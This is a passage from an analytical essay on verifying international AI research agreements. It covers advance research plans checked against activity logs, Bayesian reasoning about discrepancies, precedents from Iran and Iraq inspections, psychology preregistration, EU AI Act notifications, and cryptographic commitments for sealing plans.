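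The deal did not last long enough to test its yearly check well, so there is no long public record of success or failure. The United States withdrew in 2018. By November 2022, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow, where the deal had banned enrichment for 15 years. UN sanctions lifted under the deal returned in September 2025. The yearly check is still a useful model of what governments were willing to sign.

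### Section T

The last two rows of the table come from Section T, which covers activities that could contribute to the design of a nuclear explosive. Some of the equipment it lists also has civilian uses, so Iran could ask the Joint Commission to approve the use of detonation systems and fast cameras for non-nuclear purposes. The work would then be subject to monitoring.

In principle, this makes an inspector's job easier. Iran has to explain what the camera is for before using it, and an unapproved camera of this kind is a breach even if it is only used to film mining explosives. But Section T does not require Iran to list the cameras it already has or say where they are, and it has no equivalent of the yearly check on the enrichment plan.

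By 2017, governments were arguing about whether the IAEA had the authority to verify Section T. The text gave each side some support. The section just before it, on other ways of separating uranium isotopes, expressly gives the IAEA access to verify Iran's research, and Section T contains no such sentence. But the deal's general rules let the IAEA request access to undeclared places if it had concerns about "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA".

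The general rules for IAEA access in Iran were slow. The IAEA first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. After a request for access, the two sides had 14 days to reach an arrangement, the Joint Commission had another 7 to advise, and Iran had 3 more to comply. Because an engineer can delete a simulation in seconds, this 24-day process made the ban on simulating nuclear explosives hard to verify, even on a broad reading of the IAEA's powers. To avoid this problem, an AI agreement would have to require the records in advance and make them tamper-evident.

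### How research differs from a plant

AI research changes faster than nuclear facilities do. Inspectors at Rokkasho had years to follow the construction, and even Iran's quick change at Fordow left an arrangement of pipes that they could compare with a drawing. Ruritania's research projects run for two or three years, so an annual update can more or less keep up with them. The March run took only ten days, so under an annual system it could have finished and led to several further experiments before the laboratory had to declare it. A plan for AI research would need either frequent amendments or wording broad enough to cover dozens of runs.

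Nuclear and AI programmes also leave different physical traces. A centrifuge programme needs rotors, special materials and somewhere to spin the machines, and any of these may show up in an export record or an inspection. AI chips reveal much less about the project they are used for. An inspector could learn more about what happened on a given afternoon from an activity log than from a hall of centrifuges, but only if someone kept the log, whereas centrifuges are physically present even if no one records them.

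The last difference is the hardest to remove. The builders of a reprocessing plant know what it is supposed to do before construction starts, but researchers often don't know where a project will lead, and they have to say so if their plan is to be honest. Ruritania's ten-year plan includes a laboratory test of the laser method from 2003 to 2006, but only "depending on the results" of the earlier studies. A plan can state the question, the method, the resources and the intended use, but not what the research will find.

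Suppose the laboratory honestly declares the March run as work on a cheaper product and follows the plan exactly. On the ninth day, an engineer notices that the training method works much better than expected and would also improve the flagship. The log still matches the plan, and the laboratory has done nothing wrong so far. But it now knows how to do something the agreement forbids, which it did not know when it wrote the plan.

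## Why an advance plan could make purpose easier to check

A plan could not stop the engineer from noticing this, but it would make the laboratory commit in February to an account of the March run, before anybody asks about it. The March log may then not match that account. Without a plan, the laboratory can wait to see the inspector's evidence and then offer whichever permitted purpose fits it best.

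The case for advance plans rests on four premises:

1. The plan rules some activity out.
2. Forbidden work would leave activity in the log that the plan does not explain.
3. Permitted work seldom leaves such activity.
4. Undeclared activity is itself a breach, so the inspectorate need not prove what it was for.

If all four are true, an inspector who finds an unexplained run has evidence about the laboratory's purpose and a reason to act, without having to work out what anybody was thinking.

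Scher argues that once laboratories have to register their plans, restricted research can happen only if the authorities misjudge a plan or someone evades registration, which is itself a flagrant violation.

Scher still expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. For example, a team might file a plan for a new training method and learn that the method is restricted before spending anything on it. He also warns that the later effects of research are hard to predict, so the authorities will sometimes approve plans they should have refused.

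Scher's two explanations don't cover the honest team from the March run if it pursues its surprise result. The authorities judged the plan correctly, and nobody set out to evade registration. The argument holds in this case only if laboratories are able and required to file amendments quickly.

### Testing the premises

A plan to "improve training efficiency" rules out almost nothing a laboratory might do with a thousand chips, so hardly any log could conflict with it. The plan for the March run is easier to check because it rules out a second model, a different data source and a follow-up test on the flagship.

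Scher gives a reason to think that forbidden work would often leave a trace that the declared plan doesn't explain. Industry practitioners report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, so researchers need larger experiments to find out which are worth pursuing. He also cites a study in which the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic innovations differed between small and large scale.

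Comparing an advance plan with the activity log could distinguish the two versions of the March run. An engineer who only wants a cheap product can train one small model and check whether customers would accept it. An engineer who wants to know whether the method will work on the next flagship model has a reason to try it at several sizes and see whether the gain grows or shrinks with size. A plan to build a cheap product would explain one run, but not a second at three times the size and a third at ten times.

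An inspector can also look for activity that should be in the log but isn't. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), a paper on rules for using personal data, divides enforcement into two checks: whether a user may perform an action for a given purpose, and whether that purpose can be achieved. If the laboratory deletes the small model the day after training it, the declared purpose can no longer be achieved, and an inspector would want to know why the laboratory had used 240,000 GPU-hours on it. Scher suggests comparing a laboratory's records with visible outputs such as product releases. This would help here too, although companies cancel products for many ordinary reasons.

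These traces are weakest early in a forbidden project, when an idea may need only a few chips and some of the work may happen outside any log. A laboratory could also skip the intermediate model sizes and risk going straight to the flagship model, or declare each size as a separate product.

The claim that permitted work seldom leaves unexplained activity is more doubtful. Engineers restart failed jobs, borrow chips from each other and try things nobody thought of when writing the plan. If permitted projects leave unexplained runs as often as forbidden ones do, an inspector who finds such a run learns nothing about its purpose. Only measurement can show how often permitted projects leave them.

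The last premise is different because it is a rule that the parties can make true by writing it into their agreement. Iran's unannounced change at Fordow was a breach of this kind, whatever the reason. But failing to declare permitted research is a much smaller offence than doing forbidden research. A government deciding whether to shut down a laboratory over an unregistered run will still ask what the run was for. The rule lets inspectors demand the code and interview the engineers without first proving bad intent, but it doesn't establish how serious the breach was.

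It may also work against the first premise, because the harsher an agreement's penalties for undeclared activity, the more reason laboratories have to write plans that cover everything.

### How much a discrepancy should change an inspector's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these points. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

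odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where

likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if there is a violation ÷ chance of this evidence if there is none.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2 percent of projects at large laboratories involve restricted research. Before anyone examines a project, the odds that it does are 2 to 98.

An inspector with no plan to consult finds a training run that looks suspicious. Forbidden projects produce such a run 90 percent of the time, but permitted projects produce one 60 percent of the time, because large laboratories have many odd-looking runs. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The odds that the project is forbidden rise to about 0.031, a probability of 3 percent.

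Suppose 20 of a thousand projects involve restricted research. An inspector who has each project's plan finds a run that the plan doesn't explain in 50 percent of the forbidden projects and 5 percent of the permitted ones, which is 10 forbidden projects and 49 permitted ones. If a project has such a run, the probability of a violation is therefore 10 in 59, or 17 percent. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of a violation rise from about 0.02 to about 0.2.

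| What the inspector finds | Forbidden projects (20) | Permitted projects (980) | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious-looking run, with no plan to consult | 18 | 588 | 3% |
| A run that the plan does not explain | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| A log that matches the plan | 10 | 931 | 1% |

In this example, checking plans finds fewer of the forbidden projects than suspicion alone, 10 instead of 18, but it clears most of the permitted ones. An inspector relying on suspicion would have to investigate 606 projects to find 18 violations, while one using plans would have to investigate only 59 to find 10.

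Still, 49 of those 59 laboratories have only departed from their plans. A discrepancy therefore justifies an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. The inspectorate might ask each of the 59 for the code and an explanation. If 90 percent of the innocent laboratories and 30 percent of the violators can satisfy the inspectorate, then 7 violators and about 5 innocent laboratories will fail. A laboratory that fails has about a 59 percent chance of being a violator, which is enough to justify a much more intrusive inspection but is a poor basis for punishment.

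A clean match only halves the chance of a violation, from 2 percent to about 1 percent, because half the violators in the example leave no unexplained run. That share would probably grow as violators learned what inspectors look for. If only one violator in ten left an unexplained run, finding such a run would raise the chance of a violation from 2 percent to just 4 percent, and a clean match would hardly lower it.

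The result depends just as much on how often permitted projects leave an unexplained run. If 25 percent did, instead of 5 percent, the 17 percent would also fall to 4 percent, and the plan would be barely more useful than suspicion.

A government's conclusion also depends on how common it thought violations were before it found the discrepancy. After the same discrepancy, a government that thinks 10 percent of its rival's projects are forbidden would put the chance of a violation at 53 percent, while a more trusting government would put it at 17 percent. The two could agree about every entry in the log and still disagree about whether the other side was probably cheating.

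### Why records can refute a purpose but not prove one

Computer scientists have faced the same problem in privacy law. Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, hospital staff may use a patient's record for treatment but not for gossip, and an auditor sees only who opened the record and what they did with it. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) argue that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. By "plan" they mean the reasoning that the person followed. An auditor can't observe that reasoning, and a declared plan is only a statement about it.

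Their main example is a physician who also owns a private practice that runs a special test on X-rays. The physician takes a patient's X-ray at the hospital and sends it to the practice. Sending it is legitimate if the test is for the patient's treatment, but the physician may just want the fee.

To check the claim of treatment, the auditor builds a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the case, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. The reward measures how well the action serves one purpose, here treatment. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. Somebody who cares only about that purpose will choose, in each state, the action with the highest value of

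immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state,

and will leave out actions that contribute nothing.

In the example, the X-ray allows an immediate diagnosis 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent of cases, the physician needs the private test, which works 80 percent of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points whenever it comes, and a second opinion adds nothing.

Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the physician sent it to the practice anyway. Sending it delays the diagnosis by one step, which lowers the diagnosis's value from 12γ points to 12γ², or from 10.8 to 9.7 when γ is 0.9. A physician who cared only about treatment would never have done this, so the auditor can conclude that the physician broke the rule.

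If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was right for the patient, but a physician who wanted the fee would have sent it too. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the physician has "tenable deniability", so the audit is inconclusive.

The auditor compares all the behaviour that could have produced the log with all the behaviour that a person pursuing the claimed purpose might have shown. If the two sets don't overlap, the claim is false. If they do, the claim might be true, but some other purpose might have led to the same actions. Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance "practically impossible" in any realistic case.

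Much of the appeal of a declared plan is that it changes the kind of rule a log is checked against. Some rules forbid an action for a particular purpose, and others allow it only for listed purposes. A ban on research aimed at more capable models forbids a purpose. A log can sometimes show that a laboratory followed such a ban, because nobody with the forbidden aim would have acted as the log records. But it can't prove a violation, because actions that fit the forbidden aim may also fit an innocent one. By filing a plan, the laboratory accepts a rule that allows only one purpose, for example that a run is only for the low-price tier, and a log can prove that claim false.

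An advance plan also limits how the laboratory can explain a run afterwards. Without one, an inspector would have to rule out every permitted purpose the laboratory could think of to refute its claim that the run had a permitted purpose. If the laboratory has declared a purpose in advance, the inspector only has to rule out that one.

The method of Tschantz and colleagues would be hard to use directly on AI research. For an example with 16,250 states, a single audit took between four and seventy minutes on their laptop, and an AI laboratory would need a model with far more states. A deeper problem is that nobody knows the best sequence of experiments for making a cheap AI model. Engineers also waste computing time on bad ideas, so a poor choice of experiment doesn't refute their stated purpose the way a pointless referral refutes the physician's. A declared plan solves part of this problem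 because the laboratory itself lists the activities it expects to need, but the inspector will usually get a likelihood ratio rather than a proof.

Their definition fits how people talk about purpose. In an online survey, they described a case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist, at a hospital that allows this only for treatment. They analysed 187 responses. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95 percent said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker only wanted to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71 percent said the worker had broken the rule and 24 percent disagreed. The descriptions mentioned the worker's plan, which may have prompted people to think about it. Still, the result is relevant to research, where failure is common. If the March run produces a useless model, that doesn't show the laboratory was lying about wanting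 a useful one.

Tschantz and colleagues find some reassurance in the inconclusive cases because, at worst, somebody whose behaviour fits the permitted purpose is doing "the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is reasonable for the physician, whose patient still gets the test they needed. It is much less reassuring for the March run, because a laboratory that secretly wanted to test a method for its next flagship would learn whether the method works, however closely it followed the plan.

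### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

UN inspectors in Iraq once refuted a stated purpose mainly by comparing it with quantities and packaging. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a Special Commission to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq told the Commission that it had never had a biological weapons programme, only some basic military research by ten people.

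In 1988 Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium, the nutrient material in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which use it to diagnose infections. United Nations (1995), the Commission's April report, explains why the inspectors didn't believe Iraq.

| | Hospital use | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 200 kg a year in all of Iraq | Nearly 39,000 kg |
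| Packaging | Usually 0.1 to 1 kg, because opened medium spoils quickly | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | Many | A select few, without those that hospitals use most |
| Buyer | The health ministry's own import division | A separate import office |

At 200 kilograms a year, the hospitals would have needed 195 years to use all the medium. The manufacturer guaranteed it for four to five years, so they could have used about a thousand kilograms before the guarantee ran out. But the types of medium were suitable for growing the bacteria that produce anthrax and botulinum toxin.

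Iraq replied that the order had been a one-off mistake, but the inspectors had information that it had bought more in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had also kept placing its usual small orders, including kilograms of two media months after the other office had bought more than two tonnes of the same media.

About 22 tonnes were still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to hospitals around the country, where rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. It claimed to have sent none to regions without riots. It also produced documents to show that the health ministry had received the medium, but later admitted it had "recreated" them.

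In the terms of Tschantz and colleagues, nobody planning only for hospital supplies would have bought this. The Commission found a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials and used some of them to make biological agents, and it demanded a full account, but it did not claim to have proved that Iraq had made a weapon.

On 1 July 1995, Iraq acknowledged an offensive programme that had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. On 17 August, it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

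A US intelligence estimate, quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, attributes the first of these admissions to the evidence about growth medium. That is plausible, but Iraq was also hoping for relief from sanctions. The second admission came ten days after General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run much of the weapons work, defected to Jordan. The discrepancy gave the inspectors a good reason to keep asking, and his defection seems to have helped them learn the rest.

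The Iraqi case supports the argument more strongly than a case from AI research would. Iraq explained its growth medium only after the event, but inspectors could still show that the explanation didn't fit the evidence, because they could find out how much medium hospitals use and how suppliers normally pack it. Nobody has comparable figures for how much computing a cheap model should take, so the 240,000 GPU-hours of the March run are consistent with either purpose.

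Later imports came closer to advance declaration. Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, lists export licences for growth medium that state the quantity and the intended use. One from July 1997 covered 1,670.7 kilograms for hospital laboratories, under a UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy essential goods. This was more than eight times the annual hospital use Iraq had declared for earlier years, so it would have been reasonable to ask why. With the licence, officials could ask before the shipment left Britain, and inspectors would know afterwards how much medium they should find in hospitals.

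The missing 17 tonnes also show what can happen when people treat an unresolved discrepancy as an answer. In 1999, the Commission cautioned that many of its figures rested on accepting Iraq's basic declarations (United Nations, 1999). The American estimate still described the nature and amounts of Iraq's stored biological weapons material as unresolved. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led search found no stockpiles of biological weapons. Although the growth medium had been good evidence that Iraq once had a programme, it did little to establish what Iraq still had.

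### Moving the question to the review of plans

Everything so far assumes that the declared project was allowed. Somebody has to decide that, and for the March run the decision is difficult because the training procedure might also improve the flagship. A consistency check can show that the laboratory did what it declared, but not whether the agreement should have permitted it. An advance plan therefore seems only to move the question about purpose from the end of the project to the beginning.

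Tschantz and colleagues make much the same complaint about earlier methods for enforcing privacy rules. Some of these methods compare a person's actions with a list of approved sequences for each purpose, but rely on the auditor's intuition to decide what belongs on the list. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* identifies a related fault, which is that policies usually treat a purpose as a label with no further meaning. An inspectorate that approved any plan labelled "product development" would have both problems.

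Reviewers still have to judge purpose when a laboratory declares its plans in advance, as the objection says, but they may be able to judge it better. A log of the March run contains thousands of entries, and an inspector has to guess which of them matter and what they were for. With a specific plan, a reviewer can ask why a cheaper product needs a new training procedure and whether the old one would do. The laboratory has to answer before it gets permission, and the reviewer can refuse if the answers are poor.

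In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) find a similar advantage in the simpler problem of limiting the size of training runs. They think inspectors would have difficulty classifying what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use, especially if a state is trying to deceive them. Temporary access to the code would help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples for comparison. They also suggest that a data centre keep a register of its chips' activities. Inspectors would verify the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and check whether enough chip time remained unexplained for a violation. These checks would not establish the purpose of the work, but they would start from a definite claim, as checks against an advance plan would.

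A reviewer can also attach conditions to an approval. The inspectorate might approve the March run on condition that the laboratory file a new plan before using the training procedure on any larger model. It would then not have to decide in February whether the laboratory secretly hoped to improve its flagship, because the log would record any later use of the procedure in a larger run. Scher proposes a related check, in which inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. Neither check would detect use of the procedure on unmonitored chips.

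Reviewing plans has its own drawbacks. The reviewer has to decide before there are any results, so Scher's warning about predicting the effects of research matters most here. An inspector who reads the log afterward at least knows what happened. If the reviewer mistakenly approves restricted research, the laboratory can carry it out with official approval and a log that matches the plan perfectly. A reviewer who fears that outcome may refuse a lot of harmless work.

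Slow review is also a problem, because a committee can't take three months to review a ten-day training run. Scher's precedents are the ethics boards that review research on people and the US Food and Drug Administration's review of clinical trials, and he considers both much slower than an automated system could be. But an AI reviewer would have to be hard to fool, a difficulty Scher raises when he discusses using AI to check laboratories' code.

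Whether an advance plan answers the objection therefore depends on how much it reveals. If a plan describes the work only as "research on efficient training", a reviewer can't judge its purpose any better than an inspector could from the log. A laboratory that wants to hide its purpose has good reason to write a plan that vague.

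## How specific a research plan must be, and who may read it

A plan as vague as "improve our models" excludes nothing. Every log would match it, so an inspector would learn nothing from the match.

A research plan can be too detailed. If a laboratory declared the start time of every job, one broken network switch could delay fifty jobs and cause fifty departures from the plan. A detail is worth declaring if forbidden projects would depart from it much more often than permitted ones.

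As an example with invented numbers, suppose a plan states how many training jobs the team will run and how large its largest model will be. If 80 percent of forbidden projects and 60 percent of permitted ones run more jobs than declared, finding extra jobs has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If 30 percent of forbidden projects and 1 percent of permitted ones train a larger model than declared, finding such a model has a ratio of 30. Checking model size is therefore much more useful than checking the number of jobs, although it catches fewer violators.

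### What psychologists leave out of their plans

Psychologists have a lot of experience writing research plans in advance. In *preregistration*, researchers publish a study's design and planned analysis before they see its results. Otherwise they could try several analyses and report the one that gives the answer they hoped for. On OSF, an online registry, the number of such plans grew from 38 in 2012 to 36,675 by the end of 2019.

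Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, measured how far preregistrations limit what researchers can do later. They compared free-form registrations on OSF, which gave researchers little guidance, with structured ones, which had 26 questions with detailed instructions. Staff at the Center for Open Science checked that researchers had answered the structured questions.

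The team drew random samples of both kinds and scored each plan on 29 choices that a researcher might otherwise make after seeing the data. One is how to handle outliers, the participants whose results are far from everyone else's. A plan scored 0 if it didn't mention outliers, 1 if it mentioned them vaguely, and 2 if another researcher could tell exactly which results counted as outliers and what would happen to them. To score 3, it also had to rule out every other way of handling them, for example by stating "we will only use" this method.

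| | Free-form | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Plans scored | 53 | 52 |
| Median score (out of 3) | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Highest score of any plan | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| Mean score for handling missing data | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Mean score for the statistical criteria for a finding | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| Mean score for ruling out a different main outcome | 0 | 0 |

A randomly chosen structured plan would outscore a randomly chosen free-form one about three times in four (Cliff's delta = 0.49). But even the best plan scored less than half the maximum.

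The structured form helped most on topics covered by a specific question, such as missing data. On other topics, researchers mostly left their choices open. No plan of either kind ruled out switching to a different main outcome. Bakker and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought they could rule out other outcomes simply by not mentioning them. An AI laboratory could make the same assumption, so a form should require it to state that it will train only the models listed.

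The scorers also had trouble working out what the plans promised. The two people who read each plan agreed on the number of hypotheses in it only 14 percent of the time. An inspectorate would need to do much better, because it can't show a laboratory that its log departs from the plan if the inspectors and the laboratory disagree about what the plan means.

This is only moderate evidence that a better form produces a better plan. Researchers chose which form to use, scorers could see which form each plan used, and the staff check may have helped the structured plans. Only 5 of the 29 individual choices showed a clear difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The scale was also strict, since many people would say that stating a plan already excludes the alternatives.

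The evidence that plans leave a lot open is stronger. About 89 percent of the plans were from psychology, where a study often has a fixed design and a known end. Most of the free-form plans struck the team as sincere but incomplete. A laboratory with something to hide would also have a reason to be vague.

A precise plan takes work to write, and researchers may have to depart from it anyway. Bakker and colleagues revised the plan for their own study until a colleague gave it full marks on their scale. They still had to depart from it because one research team had withdrawn its registration and the first draw produced too few free-form plans.

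### A plan for a distillation project

Suppose a laboratory wants to reduce the cost of serving a model it has already released. It plans to use *distillation*, which means training a small model on a large one's output, as in the March run. The table gives a hypothetical plan for this work and shows how far an activity log could test each part.

| Field | What the laboratory declares | Can the log test it? |
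|---|---|---|
| Aim | Cut the cost of serving the released model | No |
| Method | Distill the released model into a smaller one | Partly, if somebody reads the code |
| Duration | 12 weeks | Yes, from the times of the jobs |
| Computing | At most 40,000 GPU-hours | Yes, by adding up the jobs |
| Data | Two named datasets | Yes for the names; the contents need a hash of each file |
| Code | One named repository | Yes, if every job records its code version |
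| AI agents | At most 200 at once | Yes, if all of them run on logged systems |
| Model size | No model larger than the released one | Yes, if jobs record the size of each model |
| Outputs | One model and one evaluation report | Partly, because "one model" is ambiguous |

A repository stores a team's code and the history of every change. A plan that names one repository is much easier to check, because any job that runs code from somewhere else departs from the plan, and an inspector can notice this without understanding the code.

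The limit on size is probably the most informative field, because a team testing a method for the next flagship will eventually want a larger run. The limit on computing covers only total GPU-hours, so the team can choose how many chips to run at once. Spread over 12 weeks, 40,000 GPU-hours would keep about 20 chips busy day and night, but the team could also use 1,000 chips for 40 hours and still match the plan.

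The plan needs to define "one model". Training software usually saves copies of a model during training, and the engineers may train dozens of tiny models to choose their settings, so a strict inspector could count a hundred models in an honest project. The laboratory could avoid this by declaring that it will keep one model at the end and delete the rest, which inspectors could also check against the log.

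Some of the "yes" answers depend on who writes the log. A laboratory could put new data in a file with the old name, so the log needs a hash of the file's contents. Inspectors might also want proof that the declared data went into the model. Scher points to a proposed method for this but considers it unready for use. He also sees difficulties in getting chips to produce proof of which model they are running, because the chips' software and hardware are proprietary.

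Even a reliable log covers only the computers it records. Baker and colleagues distinguish the task of checking that the declared uses of computing are what the declaration claims from the task of checking that there are no undeclared uses. The distillation plan helps with the first task. If the team rents chips from another company and runs 500 more agents there, the laboratory's own log could still match the plan perfectly.

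The project's aim is worth declaring, even though reviewers can't confirm it from the logs, because they can use it to judge the plan's other fields. For example, they might ask why a distillation project needs 200 agents.

### What AI developers already declare in advance

Of the rules now in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an advance declaration. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this threshold or the company learns that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission can enforce this duty with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

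The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company should know that its training compute will reach the threshold. Companies allocate compute before a large training run starts, so they should estimate the total before then. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring their compute use in case the total rises above it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

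One way to make the estimate is with the formula

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation.

For the distillation project, the product of the first two terms is 40,000 × 3,600 chip-seconds. The guidelines' worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and utilisation of 50 percent. With those figures, the project would take about 7 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/140 of the threshold.

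A notice has to contain very little. The company gives its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and describes how it made the estimate. It should be confident that the estimate is within 30 percent of the true figure. That margin is reasonable for an unfinished run, but 30 percent of 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations is about as much computing as a hundred distillation projects use.

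The guidelines also leave out much of the work that a research agreement would cover. Companies adding up the computing behind a model don't have to include computing that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans". The guidelines' example is exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. If the March run was an experiment for the next flagship, the laboratory could leave it out of the flagship's total. This makes sense for a law about the risks of finished models, but the notice therefore reveals almost nothing about research.

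A company has to reveal more if it wants an exception on the grounds that its model is above the threshold but doesn't present the risks the Act is concerned with. The European Commission strongly advises such a company to describe the model's design, data, training techniques and expected abilities. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company must notify it again when any of the facts behind the decision change substantially. This second notice is a little like an amendment to a research plan. The exception also suggests that laboratories may provide detailed plans if they get something in return.

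In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule, under which companies would report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including runs they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Neither side could carry out a training run above a certain size without declaring it in advance and letting the other side monitor it. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed body would compare those records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

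This agreement would let both countries keep developing AI, but its purpose would be to warn each of how far the other had got. According to the article, this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have no reason to give it away.

All three notices concern training runs, and none would require a laboratory to declare a research project. The distillation project would fall far below the European and American thresholds, as would a small experiment with a dangerous new method.

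### Sealing a plan until later

A specific plan is useful to competitors as well as inspectors. Anyone who read the distillation plan would learn which datasets the laboratory trusts, and that it finds its released model expensive to serve and hopes to have a cheaper one in about three months. With fifty such plans, a competitor could work out much of the laboratory's strategy for the year.

Governments face a more serious version of this problem. The United States has asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear sites and weapons as an early step towards disarmament. North Korea has reason to fear that the American military would use such a list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea fix the contents of the whole list at the start and reveal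 them one site at a time.

The basic tool is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope that the sender can't change. A laboratory could use one for a research plan as follows:

1. The laboratory writes the plan and adds two long random numbers, one of its own and one from the inspectorate.
2. It puts all of this through a hash function and sends only the result, a string of 256 ones and zeros, to the inspectorate.
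3. It does the work.
4. It gives the inspectorate the plan and both random numbers. The inspectorate repeats the calculation and checks that it gets the same string.

In symbols,

c = H(r₁ ‖ r₂ ‖ plan),

where c is the string, H is the hash function, r₁ and r₂ are the random numbers, and ‖ means that the laboratory joins the pieces end to end.

The laboratory can't change the plan after sending c without being detected, unless it finds a second plan that gives the same string. With a good hash function of this length, finding one by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and so would recovering the plan from c. Preparing two plans with the same string before sending it would take fewer attempts, but still around 2¹²⁸.

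The laboratory's random number keeps competitors from guessing the plan. Without it, a competitor who suspected that the plan was a standard form with a few round numbers could hash every likely version until one matched the commitment. The inspectorate's random number proves that the laboratory made the commitment after receiving that number, so the laboratory can't reuse an old commitment.

Hash functions can become insecure. Researchers found two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, as cryptographers had expected for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the result stays secure as long as one of them does. Each government could then contribute a function it trusts.

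### Opening one part at a time

With a single commitment, the laboratory has to reveal either the whole plan or none of it. Philippe and colleagues solve this with a *Merkle tree*, in which the hashes of separate pieces combine in pairs until only one is left. Suppose the laboratory divides the distillation plan into four parts: its limits on time, computing and agents; its data; its code; and its aim and method. It adds a random number to each part and calculates the hashes h₁ to h₄. Then it calculates

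h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), and root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

The laboratory sends the inspectorate only the root. To open the first part later, it sends that part, its random number, h₂ and h₃₄. The inspectorate calculates h₁, then h₁₂, then the root, and checks that the result matches the root it received earlier. It can then compare the limits with the log without learning anything about the data, the code or the aim.

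For North Korea, the tree has a place for every point on a map grid spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart. The grid has 151,200 points, although the country may have only 100 to 200 sites to declare. At each point, North Korea commits either to a description of the site or to a statement that nothing is there, and outsiders can't tell which. If American intelligence notices something suspicious, the United States can name the coordinates, and North Korea can open that one point to show whether it declared a site there. Inspectors can visit later if it did, but they need to go and look if it didn't.

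Without the map, a sealed declaration would be easy to abuse. A laboratory could file five sealed plans for the same project and later open whichever one fits the log. It can't do this if each project has only one place in the tree. Research projects have no map coordinates, but a tree could have a numbered place for each code repository. An inspector who found an unfamiliar job in the log could name its repository, and the laboratory would have to open that place and show either a plan or that none was filed. If every tree had the same number of places, outsiders couldn't count the laboratory's projects.

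Amendments could work similarly. Philippe and colleagues describe a state that makes a new signed commitment every period and chains it to the previous one, as a tamper-evident log chains its entries. A laboratory that did this every week could prove that it had changed the distillation plan before the work changed, not after an inspector asked.

Sealing protects the plan from competitors and from later rewriting, but a plan as vague as "improve our models" is useless even when sealed. A laboratory can also refuse to unseal its plan, so an agreement would have to treat refusal as a breach.

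The larger problem is that nobody can review a sealed plan before the work starts. The inspectorate can still check later whether the work matched the plan, but it can't ask beforehand why the laboratory needs a new training procedure, attach a condition or refuse permission. If it opens the plan after 12 weeks and finds that the project was restricted research, the laboratory already has the result. North Korea's list has less of this problem because it describes weapons and sites that already exist.

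### More assurance and more exposure

Somebody therefore has to read at least part of the plan in advance, and the laboratory has to worry about what they might do with it. Negotiators of a ban on all nuclear tests faced a similar problem. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit, but a visit was also an opportunity to spy. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

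War on the Rocks uses this episode to argue that AI agreements will face a worse version of the same trade-off. To check the size of a training run, inspectors may want to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

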